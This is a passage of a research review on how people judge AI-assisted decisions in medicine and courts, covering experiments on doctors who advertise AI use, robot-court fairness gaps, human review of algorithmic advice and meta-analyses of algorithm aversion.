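In the surveys, large majorities wanted providers to tell them about AI, but people may think less of doctors who do. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Some advertisements did not mention AI, and others said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. All three uses lowered ratings of competence, trustworthiness and empathy. On a five-point scale, trustworthiness fell from 3.88 to between 3.61 and 3.66. The declines across the three qualities were small, ranging from 0.16 to 0.34 standard deviations.

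Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, tested the idea again with 1,030 Americans. Participants saw doctors who advertised using AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who advertised never using it. They were also less willing to book an appointment with the AI-using doctors or follow their treatment plans, and more inclined to seek a second opinion. The penalty for advertising AI use varied little with the doctor's age, sex or race.

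Other experiments have found no clear penalty for doctors who use AI. In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024), 398 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel read about a doctor treating either a newborn with possible sepsis or an adult with arthritis. Trust was high whether or not the doctor used AI support, with no significant overall difference in either case.

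Part of this conflict may come from sample size. Zondag and colleagues had only about 92 people in each group for the sepsis case. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but would usually miss effects as small as those in the 2025 advertisements. The median ratings of competence and integrity in the sepsis case were slightly lower with AI. The drop was statistically significant among women, but the researchers checked several characteristics in two cases, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

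Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because people accept a doctor who uses AI to analyse but object to one who uses it to diagnose. Their own results fit this explanation, but those of the 2025 advertisement experiment don't, because even AI for administration lowered the ratings there and the ratings did not differ significantly between the three uses.

I find the amount of information a better explanation for the advertisements.

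An advertisement contains a photograph, a name and a few lines of text, so a single mention of AI strongly affects readers' judgments. Participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' study read about a whole consultation, and those in Zondag and colleagues' study read about a specific treatment recommendation. In the qualitative study *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that a doctor's use of AI would not change their opinion of the doctor, some because they knew the doctor personally.

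The comparison group in the 2026 experiment saw advertisements promising that the doctor "never" uses AI. That promise may itself attract people, so the experiment could have measured a reward for abstaining as well as a penalty for use. The effect on willingness to book was roughly 0.55 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for diagnostic and therapeutic AI in 2025. The larger effect is only weak evidence of such a reward, because the 2026 experiment also averaged each person's ratings of three advertisements, which reduces noise and makes an effect look larger when expressed in standard deviations.

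Age does not fully explain the different results. The 2026 penalty was larger among people under 45, which is consistent with the result for the Dutch patients, who were about 60 on average. But Schaffernak and colleagues' participants were younger still and did not penalise descriptive AI.

### Dignity

A patient can trust a diagnosis and still feel dehumanized. Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, measured this aspect of interactional fairness with 20 vignettes. In each, a human professional or an AI app either diagnosed a condition, such as skin cancer, or allocated a scarce resource (a kidney or a ventilator), and the outcome was positive or negative for the patient. The 478 North American participants each read two or three vignettes and rated, among other things, whether they had been treated with dignity and whether the decision-maker was treating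 them "as if I were an object".

In the diagnostic cases, ratings of respectful treatment depended more on who made the decision than on the outcome. People who received a diagnosis rated how respectfully they were treated at 3.69 out of 5 when a human made the diagnosis and 3.39 when the app did. In the allocation cases, the outcome mattered more. When a human decided, the rating was 3.55 among people who got the resource and 3.06 among those who did not. The differences between human and app were not significant in these cases.

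Feelings of dehumanisation depended on the decision-maker in both kinds of case. Participants felt more dehumanised when an app gave them a kidney or ventilator (3.31) than when a human refused them one (3.01). This is strong evidence against the idea that people care only about what they get. The ratings are harder to interpret for an app, which has no attitude towards anyone. One participant wrote that the app "can't really treat any[one] with or without dignity".

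In the skin cancer vignette, Formosa and colleagues counted receiving a diagnosis as the positive outcome, reasoning that it explains the patient's symptoms. But someone who goes to a clinic hoping to hear that a mole is harmless would consider a diagnosis the negative outcome, and one participant felt fairly treated because the result was no disease.

The app decides alone, so these results apply to DERM's autonomous discharges and only indirectly to its second reads. A doctor's involvement might restore the sense of dignity, but might not if the doctor only passes on the label. *Public evaluations of AI-mediated healthcare*, a Finnish survey by Piispanen, Kauttonen and colleagues, found that some people who were worried about AI for patients with special needs described such care in their own words as dehumanising and wanted to keep access to a human.

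### When people mistrust the doctor

Preferring human decisions requires some trust in the people who make them. Lee and Rich recruited similar numbers of Black and white Americans because Black Americans have, on average, more reason to mistrust medicine. A week before the skin cancer vignette, the 187 participants answered questions about how doctors treat people of their ethnic group. Lee and Rich then split them at the median into a low-mistrust group, about 80% white, and a high-mistrust group, about 73% Black.

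Among participants with low mistrust of doctors, the physician's decision scored 5.99 for fairness and the AI's 5.18, a gap of 0.81. In the high-mistrust group, the scores were 5.17 and 4.81, a gap of 0.36 that was not statistically significant. The gap was smaller because both ratings were lower in the high-mistrust group, but the physician's was lower by more.

Lee and Rich conclude that the usual preference for human decisions holds only among people with low mistrust, but their estimates are too uncertain to establish that. The preference was significant in one group and not in the other, which does not show that the groups differ. It differs by 0.45 points between the groups, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.33 for that difference, so it could well be due to chance. The hypothesis is plausible and important, but testing it requires a larger experiment.

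Within the high-mistrust group, Black participants trusted the decisions less than white participants did (4.60 compared with 5.46), regardless of who made them, so race and mistrust are not interchangeable. Rossi and colleagues also found that people who reported more discrimination in medical settings had less trust in all three sources of advice.

Lee and Rich also interviewed 21 people, most of them with medium or high mistrust. Six thought AI could not be unfair, and three of these, two of them Black, saw it as a possible way to avoid biased doctors. Six others, all Black, suspected that the AI would be biased and wanted to know how accurate it was on darker skin. The same history of poor treatment can therefore lead one patient to welcome AI and another to fear it, even if both rate their trust in their doctors identically. NICE's committee also asked how accurate DERM was on darker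 skin.

### Blame when the doctor overrules the AI

Schaffernak and colleagues describe an experiment in which laypeople assessed a fictitious malpractice case. A physician had read a CT scan and disagreed with AI advice that turned out to be correct. Participants penalised a physician who read the scan once, with the AI's advice in view, more than one who read it first without the advice and then again with it.

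The sequential procedure that raised patients' trust thus also gave the doctor some protection from blame. Perhaps people treat an independent first reading as proof that the doctor was careful, even when the doctor's conclusion is wrong. But a dermatologist who expects to be punished for overruling a correct label has a reason to go along with a doubtful one on the second read, and patients would then lose the independent judgement they wanted from the doctor.

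Doctors who follow incorrect AI advice can say in their defense that a validated system gave the same answer, but the patient can reply that catching the system's mistakes was the doctor's job. Researchers cannot use laypeople's judgments of doctors who ignored good advice to infer which of these arguments laypeople find more convincing.

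## Experiments on judges, bail and sentencing with AI advice

Unlike a patient offered a treatment that an AI suggested, a defendant cannot refuse a bail order. Courts depend on people accepting decisions that go against them. Psychologists have studied for decades why people do so, and their work can be used to predict how people would respond to a machine judge.

### Procedural justice theory

Early justice researchers studied how people react to unequal shares. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker examined how authorities decide those shares, and argued that people value a procedure that lets them put their case to the decision-maker. E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added that people see a procedure as a sign of their standing in the community.

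According to this theory, people consider whether an authority decides neutrally, carefully and openly, and whether it treats them with dignity and respect. Those who think the procedure was fair are more likely to accept a ruling and obey the law, which links procedural fairness to legitimacy.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) identify voice and justification as two parts of the theory that matter especially for AI. Voice is the chance to tell your side. If people value a hearing because it might change the result, a hearing before a machine should help too, provided they believe the machine takes in what they say. It should help much less if they value being listened to as a sign of respect, since a program doesn't respect anyone. But research on computers as "social actors" suggests that people might feel heard anyway, because they apply social rules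 to computers even when they know the rules don't fit.

Justification means giving reasons for a decision, which reassures people, especially those who lose the case, that the judge was impartial. Personal grudges don't influence a machine, so its decisions might need less explaining. But a machine trained on biased past decisions can repeat the bias, which gives people more reason to ask how it works. The theory therefore suggests that the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine judges will be wide in cases that call for empathy and moral judgement and narrow in cases that depend on a plain fact. It does not imply that people will reject machine judges everywhere.

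### The robot court experiments

Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 Americans in September 2020, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each read one story about John Smith, aged 25. John wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller had a fatal heart attack during John's robbery. The decision always went against him, and in the manslaughter story he got the maximum sentence of 15 years.

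The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was interpretable. The stories presented both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In hearings with the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. When the reasoning was interpretable, anyone could follow a flowchart and see how much each factor mattered. Otherwise, it was too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

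Across all the stories, the human–AI fairness gap was 0.47 points. A hearing and interpretable reasoning each raised ratings by about 0.30. The published regression gives these averages for each kind of case, with the gaps worked out before rounding:

| Decision | Human | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a camera | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

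The gap was widest for sentencing, as the theory suggests, but the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that human judges have no special advantage in cases that call for moral judgement. The study was too small to support much of a conclusion either way, because the sentencing gap could be up to 0.65 points wider than the refund gap and still be within the margin of error. Other research is mixed. *Algorithms in the court* cites some studies in which the gap depends on the task and others in which people rate algorithms as less fair because they lack intuition.

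In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. This time the gap was 0.58 points, about a third of a standard deviation. On average, a hearing added 0.29 points and interpretable reasoning added 0.30.

The regression for this study also allows a comparison of particular procedures. A human judge who held no hearing scored 4.592. Replacing the human with an algorithm cost 0.516 points. A hearing added 0.355 points for the human judge, and 0.129 less than that for the algorithm:

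human with a hearing = 4.592 + 0.355 = 4.947

AI without a hearing = 4.592 − 0.516 = 4.076

AI with a hearing = 4.592 − 0.516 + 0.355 − 0.129 = 4.302

Holding a hearing raised the AI judge's score from 4.076, closing a little under half of the gap with a human judge who holds no hearing (4.592). Interpretable reasoning can close the rest. On average, the two features together added 0.582 points (0.287 + 0.295), enough to cancel the overall gap of 0.578. Accordingly, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an AI with both features and a human judge with neither, a result they call "algorithmic offsetting".

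A hearing offsets the human judge's advantage only if the AI holds one and the human judge does not. The human judge led by 0.645 points when both held a hearing and by 0.516 when neither did. A court that decides cases without hearings might therefore close the gap by adding hearings before an AI, but a court that already hears defendants, as in Dane County, could not.

It is still unclear whether a hearing matters less before an algorithm than before a human. In the 2020 study, a hearing added 0.47 points for a human and 0.13 for an algorithm, and in 2021 it added 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues rightly reject the idea that people find a robot hearing meaningless. But the hearing added more for a human both times, and the precision-weighted average difference is 0.17 points, with a standard error of 0.09. Part of the value of a hearing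 may therefore depend on having a human listen.

### Why people rated the machine lower

Participants also rated whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments, whether the decision-maker understood his perspective, whether it considered all the relevant facts, and how often its decisions would be correct. Chen and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the fairness gap between human and machine each belief accounts for. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, people who considered a decision-maker equally accurate would rate it equally fair whether it was a human or a machine.

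In the bail study, perceived accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0% and voice for 2.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that "hard" factors explain more of the gap than distinctively human ones do, and that the gap could shrink or even reverse as people see machines become more accurate.

The low figure for voice is not very surprising, because the story stated whether John had a hearing, and did so equally often for human and machine. This left little room for voice to differ between them. Voice still mattered, as ratings fell when John had no hearing.

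The figure for accuracy is also uncertain, because the researchers could not randomly assign people's beliefs about accuracy. Participants who dislike the idea of a robot judge may rate it as less accurate as well as less fair. Perceived accuracy would then appear to explain a dislike that came first. The analysis adjusts for people's trust in legal authorities, but this does not remove the problem. The stories also described the algorithm as very accurate, so telling people this does not seem to be enough to convince them.

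### When a human reviews the advice

Courts mostly use AI to advise judges, which the robot court experiments did not test. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested several degrees of human involvement with 1,598 American online workers. Participants read about police deciding whether to search everyone in an area for weapons, a school choosing students, and officials matching refugees with towns. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

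| Who decides | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human who consults an algorithm and always does a separate analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People considered the careful combination significantly fairer than any other option, and full automation the least fair. They saw no difference in fairness between a human who usually relied on the algorithm and one who had no algorithm.

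Perceived accuracy explained less of the penalty for full automation here than in the robot court. Participants thought a human alone and an algorithm alone were about equally accurate, and adjusting for perceived accuracy hardly changed the penalty. The difference may be because John Smith always lost in the robot court, which could lead people to suspect a mistake, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not say how any case turned out.

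In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority. The hybrid procedure eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, published an abstract of an earlier version, in which the human judge conducted either a thorough or a brief review, both with and without the algorithm's help.

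Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar pattern among 264 participants. People rated an AI judge lower than a human judge on procedural and interactional fairness, and a hybrid judge about the same as the human. The groups of roughly 90 people were too small to detect modest differences, so the study adds only a little to the evidence that people rate hybrid and human judges equally.

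Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise two older American studies of bail with conflicting results. Simmons (2018) found no difference in perceived fairness between judges with and without the help of a "computer program". Wang (2018), with a representative sample, found that people liked the use of an algorithm less than other expert procedures.

It is also unclear whether people rate a decision-maker higher for a thorough review. In the 2022 experiment, the human who always did a separate analysis scored 0.36 points more than the one who usually relied on the algorithm. In the 2026 experiments, how closely the judge looked made no difference to participants. The wording may explain the different results. In the 2022 text, the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", so in most cases no human analysed the facts. Even a brief review involves a human in every case,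 and people may care about that but not about how long the review takes.

### Human-washing

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this insensitivity encourages "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. If a risk score exaggerates the danger from certain defendants and a judge approves every recommendation after a glance, the same people go to jail, because of the same errors, as under full automation. Yet the public would rate the procedure as highly as one in which a judge had worked through each file. A court that cared only about public acceptance would therefore have no reason to fund a more careful review.

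Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia similarly worry that their own remedies could raise fairness ratings without making the procedure fairer. A court could hold long hearings that never affect the machine's decision, or issue explanations that placate people but are untrue.

The participants may have been right to be satisfied with a brief review. Even a quick look can catch an absurd recommendation, and a human judge makes the decision easier to contest because the defendant has someone to argue with. But participants may also have assumed that any review by a judge is serious. Fairness ratings cannot separate these explanations, but interviewers could ask people what they imagine the judge doing.

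Real judges often scrutinize AI advice rather than simply accept it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions in *Man and Machine*, and find that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who frequently override them. The Dane County judge also often departed from the recommendation. But overriding a score does not prove that the judge reviewed it well, since the advice may have been sound.

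### Race and mistrust

In the 2026 experiments, human review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. ACLE reports that in the earlier version of the study, the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among white ones.

Mistrust of judges could explain why the gap is smaller, as Lee and Rich suggested for patients who mistrust doctors. But it does not explain why a judge's review only partly closes the gap, because mistrust should lower ratings about equally for judges who read AI advice and judges who work alone. If judges who read AI advice still score lower, people probably object to the algorithm itself and doubt that the judge will correct it.

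Some evidence supports such doubts. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine and colleagues, 2025) compares how people of different races see judges who use AI and judges who rely on their own expertise. The paper cites research showing that AI models' output reflects covert stereotypes about speakers of African American English that are more negative than any researchers have recorded about African Americans.

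This finding is a problem for algorithmic offsetting. In the hearing that raised the robot court's fairness ratings, a computer transcribed John's speech so that an algorithm could assess his credibility. If the algorithm is biased against a dialect, a hearing could make the procedure look fairer to the public while making the result less fair to defendants who speak it.

Mistrust of people in authority can also make a machine more attractive. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that Black citizens were underrepresented in the local police.

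### Which algorithm people consider fair

People may also disagree about what a fair algorithm should do. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, studied this with 1,193 Americans. About half read about an algorithm that recommends whom a company should interview, and the others about one that recommends whom a court should release on bail. The researchers varied whether the algorithm treated similar people equally regardless of their group, favoured historically privileged groups, or favoured historically marginalised groups (which they call "affirmative"). A control group read nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups.

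Participants of all races and political views liked the equal-treatment algorithm and condemned the one that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In the bail study, white participants rated it as negatively as the one that favoured the privileged, while participants of other races rated it as positively as the equal-treatment algorithm. In the hiring study, liberals liked it as much as the equal-treatment algorithm, while conservatives found it as unfair as the one that favoured the privileged.

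The disagreement about bail may be partly about facts. The algorithm in the story scored defendants on their charges and criminal records. If police have arrested members of one group more readily, two people who behaved alike can have different records, and treating equal records equally disadvantages the group that police watched more closely. Supporters of affirmative algorithms therefore propose lowering the scores of groups that police have targeted too heavily. Opponents see this as another form of discrimination.

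White participants in the bail study were less likely than others to name racial minorities when asked which groups had been marginalised. This fits the idea that people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who has suffered injustice. However, telling some participants that certain groups face continuing discrimination had no significant effect on their ratings, so a short statement of facts seems unlikely to reduce this disagreement.

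The contrast between a racial split over bail and a political split over hiring is uncertain, because liberals also rated the affirmative bail algorithm more favourably, though the difference was not statistically significant. The "non-white" category combined Black, Asian and multiracial participants, whose experiences of the courts may differ greatly, so the racial split does not show what Black Americans in particular think.

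These results complicate the case for the hybrid procedure, because a judge who corrects a biased score could look fair to one group of onlookers and unfair to another, even if they all agree that a human should have the final say.

### Jurors who hear from a judge and an AI

In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) tested whose advice people would follow, which fairness ratings do not show. They based two experiments on Japan's system, in which professional and lay judges decide verdicts and sentences together. Participants imagined being jurors in a murder case in which a judge and an AI disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

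Some participants read about a defendant with strong mitigating circumstances. In the first experiment, a woman had killed her husband, who regularly abused her. In the second, a son had killed his mother, who had terminal cancer and wanted to die. The researchers expected participants to side with the judge in these cases, because people tend to think AI is poor at understanding feelings.

Mitigating circumstances reduced the average rating from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. Ratings did not differ significantly depending on whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison. Watamura and colleagues conclude that people gave equal weight to the judge's and the AI's recommendations.

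The design cannot support that conclusion, because every participant received one recommendation each way and nobody decided without advice. Jurors who ignored both the judge and the AI would have produced the same result. The large effect of the circumstances makes this quite possible. The researchers also excluded more than half of the participants in each experiment for failing attention checks, which left 787 and 860 people. The main results therefore come from people who read the stories carefully.

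Watamura and colleagues summarise earlier experiments showing that people's responses to AI depend on context. Japanese participants who sentenced a defendant for robbery and homicide considered both human and AI opinions, but deferred more to human experts when they wanted a heavier sentence. In a study of divorce cases, people trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one, and trusted the algorithm even less when the partner had mental health problems. In another experiment, however, people trusted a robot judge as much as a human one when the robot showed empathy towards the defendant. This supports the procedural justice view that people care about how a judge treats them, and suggests that the appearance of empathy may be enough to earn trust.

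### Responsibility for a bail decision

A bail decision can free someone who then commits a violent crime, or keep someone who posed no danger in jail for months. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) used bail cases to study how people assign responsibility to human and AI advisers and decision-makers. They asked separately about several meanings of responsibility, including causing an outcome, deserving blame for it and having an obligation to do the task well.

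People blamed AI and humans about equally for the same task. In driving, people blame the machine more, so findings about blame there may not apply to courts. People also expected both humans and AI to justify their decisions, which is consistent with the finding that people rated both human and AI judges higher when their reasoning was interpretable.

The difference was in responsibility for present and future conduct, which people assigned more to humans than to AI. This may help explain why a brief human review raises perceived fairness so much. A judge who only glances at a score still has a duty to get the decision right. The experiments on hybrid procedures did not test this explanation, but researchers could do so by varying whether the reviewing judge has to answer for mistakes.

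If the explanation is correct, human-washing could also harm the reviewer. A judge with two minutes per case would be held responsible for errors that nobody could find in that time, while the company that built the score and the officials who adopted it might escape scrutiny.

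## Whether the preference for human decisions depends on how it is measured

Most of the experiments on medicine and the courts found that people rate a decision higher when a human makes it or at least reviews it. Psychologists who study how people use advice have found both this preference and its opposite. Which one they find depends largely on whether they ask participants to rate a decision, choose an adviser, follow a recommendation or live with a result.

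### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's. A 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made the term well known. Their participants could base forecasts on a statistical model or on human judgement, and those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when the human had made larger ones. In 2019, Logg and colleagues published evidence of the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. The MIT news article *How we really judge AI* (2025) cites both papers as examples of the field's seemingly disparate findings.

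The two results are compatible, since a person can prefer an algorithm's advice at first and abandon it after one visible error. The researchers also measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between the model and a human, while Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved their own estimates towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

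Someone who first guesses 40, reads an algorithm's advice of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. They relied on the algorithm as much as on their own judgement, but might still pick a human if they could have only one adviser.

Participants in both papers were users, so neither paper tested how people respond to an algorithm's decision about themselves.

### Capability and personalisation

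In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. According to their capability–personalization framework, people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not require attention to their individual characteristics. Otherwise, they prefer a human. The second condition extends the idea of uniqueness neglect from medicine to decisions in general.

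Qin and colleagues tested the framework with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 decision contexts, such as cancer diagnosis. According to MIT's Sloan business school, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task called for personalisation.

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert each result to a common measure, Cohen's d:

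d = (average response to the AI − average response to the human) / standard deviation of the responses

The standard deviation describes how widely individual responses vary. A d of −0.5 means the AI's average was half a standard deviation below the human's, whether participants answered on a five-point or a seven-point scale.

The average d was 0.27 in contexts that met both conditions and −0.50 in the others. In their supplement, Qin and colleagues also give averages for all four combinations after removing eight outliers. The table adds an example decision to each combination, but each figure is the average for all the contexts in that cell.

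| | Personalisation seems unnecessary | Personalisation seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | Detecting fraud (0.27) | Diagnosing skin cancer with AI that is more accurate than doctors (−0.43) |
| **AI seems less capable** | Deciding on a refund for a camera (−0.47) | Setting bail (−0.36) |

The examples in the top row come from MIT's accounts of the research. Those in the bottom row come from the robot court experiments, and their placement is a judgement based on participants' doubts about the algorithm's accuracy.

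Failing both conditions was no worse than failing one. Better accuracy alone should therefore not make patients prefer a system like DERM to a dermatologist if they believe that a diagnosis requires attention to them as individuals. Accuracy could still reduce their resistance, as it did in the American experiment on AI clinics.

Personalisation also seems to involve more than emotion. When Qin and colleagues replaced personalisation with ratings of how emotional each context was, the framework no longer predicted where people would prefer AI.

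The main weakness of the test is that coders, rather than participants, rated capability and personalisation. The oldest studies date from around 2000, and their participants may have had a very different idea of what computers could do. The test may also be circular, because coders who sense that people dislike AI in therapy may rate it as less capable there for that reason. The ratings would then partly reflect the dislike they are meant to predict.

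People can also classify the same context differently. A patient who has had bad experiences with doctors may place skin cancer diagnosis in a different cell from a patient who trusts them. Qin and colleagues estimate that, even in the cell where people on average preferred AI, the true effects in individual studies mostly range from −0.14 to 0.67, so some of those contexts probably produce a slight preference for humans.

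### An average of −0.21

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 consumers and found a small average preference for humans (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who saw a human would respond more favourably than one who saw an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference would be about 0.3 points. The fairness gap in the larger robot court experiment was somewhat larger, at about a third of a standard deviation.

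The average conceals very different results. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of the analysis, gives a range of −1.20 to 0.78 within which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. The estimated spread implies that people favour the AI in roughly a third of the situations that researchers have studied. The output also gives averages for particular kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Average d |
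|---|---|---|
| AI with extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| AI with limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
| AI against a human expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| AI against a human non-expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 |
| Health care | 55 | −0.19 |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 |
| Law and public safety | 28 | −0.45 |

The autonomy result matters most for AI-assisted decisions. People clearly preferred humans to AI that acted largely by itself, but not to AI with limited autonomy. This agrees with the court experiments in which human review closed the fairness gap. Full automation accounts for four fifths of the data, so the headline figure mostly describes that case.

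The preference also depends on which human the AI is compared with. People preferred experts to AI but had no preference between AI and non-experts. Patients may therefore be more likely to reject DERM if they compare it with a dermatologist than if they compare it with an overworked general practitioner or with months of waiting.

Americans' dislike of AI in insurance claims suggests that people will also resist it in benefits offices. The figure for social welfare supports this expectation, but it is based on only 15 effect sizes, which could have come from a handful of experiments.

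A study's design can change the result even when the decision being judged is the same. In studies where each participant judged both a human and an AI, the average d was −0.38, twice the −0.19 in studies where each participant judged only one. Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation of AI when participants judged only one. Comparing the two side by side may draw attention to what the AI lacks, or it may let people express a preference they could not express when judging only one. Survey questions that ask people to choose between a doctor and an AI resemble the side-by-side studies, so they may overstate the resistance patients would show if a hospital offered them only one.

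### Whether the preference is fading

Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion has weakened over time. The average d was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, it was 0.02 for cognitive responses, such as judgements of competence, −0.17 for emotional responses and −0.19 for behavioural ones. Consumers considered AI about as competent as a human but still liked it less.

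*Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, says that resistance has declined, especially since ChatGPT and similar tools appeared in 2022. The data support that claim only weakly because the newest studies date from 2023. Researchers may also have changed what they study. If more of the recent experiments concern entertainment or office work and fewer concern the law, average resistance will move towards zero even if nobody has changed their mind about any particular use.

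Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that the effects shrink as studies become more realistic. This would be important if true, since most of what researchers know about reactions to AI decisions comes from short written stories. Their output offers only modest support:

- Studies that measured actual behaviour had an average d of −0.14, compared with −0.23 for the rest.
- Studies in which choices had real consequences for participants, such as payment, averaged −0.16, compared with −0.22.
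- Field studies averaged −0.25, compared with −0.21, which is a difference in the wrong direction.

None of these differences is statistically significant, so a trend can only be argued from several features together. Only 21 of the 440 effect sizes come from field studies, too few to show whether the preference for humans persists or disappears in real life.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree about robots

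The two meta-analyses contradict each other about AI with a physical body. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded more negatively to robots (average d = −0.83) than to algorithms (average d = −0.24). Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated tangible robots more than algorithms.

The figure of −0.83 comes from only 13 effect sizes. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms in place of human staff, with 264 effect sizes for robots. It reports correlations (r), which for small effects are about half the size of d. The average was −0.167 for robots and −0.105 for algorithms, or roughly −0.34 and −0.21 in d. Robots did worse than algorithms, but by much less than Zehnle and colleagues' figures suggest.

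Robots' disadvantage also depended on the question. Customers found robots much less warm and less humanlike than algorithms, but their opinions of the firm did not differ significantly depending on which it used. A meta-analysis with many ratings of warmth will therefore show a dislike of robots that may not appear in one with mostly other measures.

The robots' tasks may explain more of the conflict. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives restaurant service robots as an example of the tangible AI that people appreciate. Carrying plates requires little personal attention, whereas many of the algorithms in Qin and colleagues' data assess people for jobs or medical treatment. The difference between attitudes to robots and algorithms may therefore partly reflect the difference between easy and sensitive tasks. To test this, researchers would have to compare a robot and an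 algorithm that do the same task.

Esade's article offers another explanation for the dislike of robots, the "uncanny valley", in which machines that look almost human make people uneasy. Gelbrich and colleagues' results count against this explanation. Customers responded better to robots that looked more human, with no sign of a dip for robots that looked almost human.

Neither DERM nor the PSA has a body, so the dispute matters here mainly for the wording of studies. Valenzuela attributes the strongest negative responses to labels that emphasise a physical body. An experimenter who calls a sentencing program a "robot judge" may therefore measure a reaction to robots that people would not have to the software.

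### Customers' opinions and their choices

Gelbrich and colleagues also separated what customers thought from what they did. Negative figures mean a worse response to the automated agent than to a human:

| Customers' response | Effect sizes | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth | 66 | −0.227 |
| Perceived competence | 88 | −0.135 |
| Opinion of the agent, such as trust in it | 154 | −0.193 |
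| Opinion of the firm | 272 | −0.074 |
| Intentions towards the agent | 42 | −0.217 |
| Intentions towards the firm | 169 | −0.120 |
| Behaviour towards the agent, such as choosing it | 51 | −0.021 |
| Behaviour towards the firm, such as buying | 24 | −0.014 |

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but choose them and buy from them as readily as they would with human staff. The contrast is clearest in responses to the agent itself, where intentions averaged −0.217 and behaviour −0.021. That difference is about three times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. In responses to the firm, the difference between intentions and behaviour could be due to chance.

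Failing to find an effect on behaviour also doesn't show that there is none. Given the standard errors, the true correlation could be about −0.12 for either kind of behaviour. That would be more negative than the correlation for customers' average opinion of the firm, which was statistically significant.

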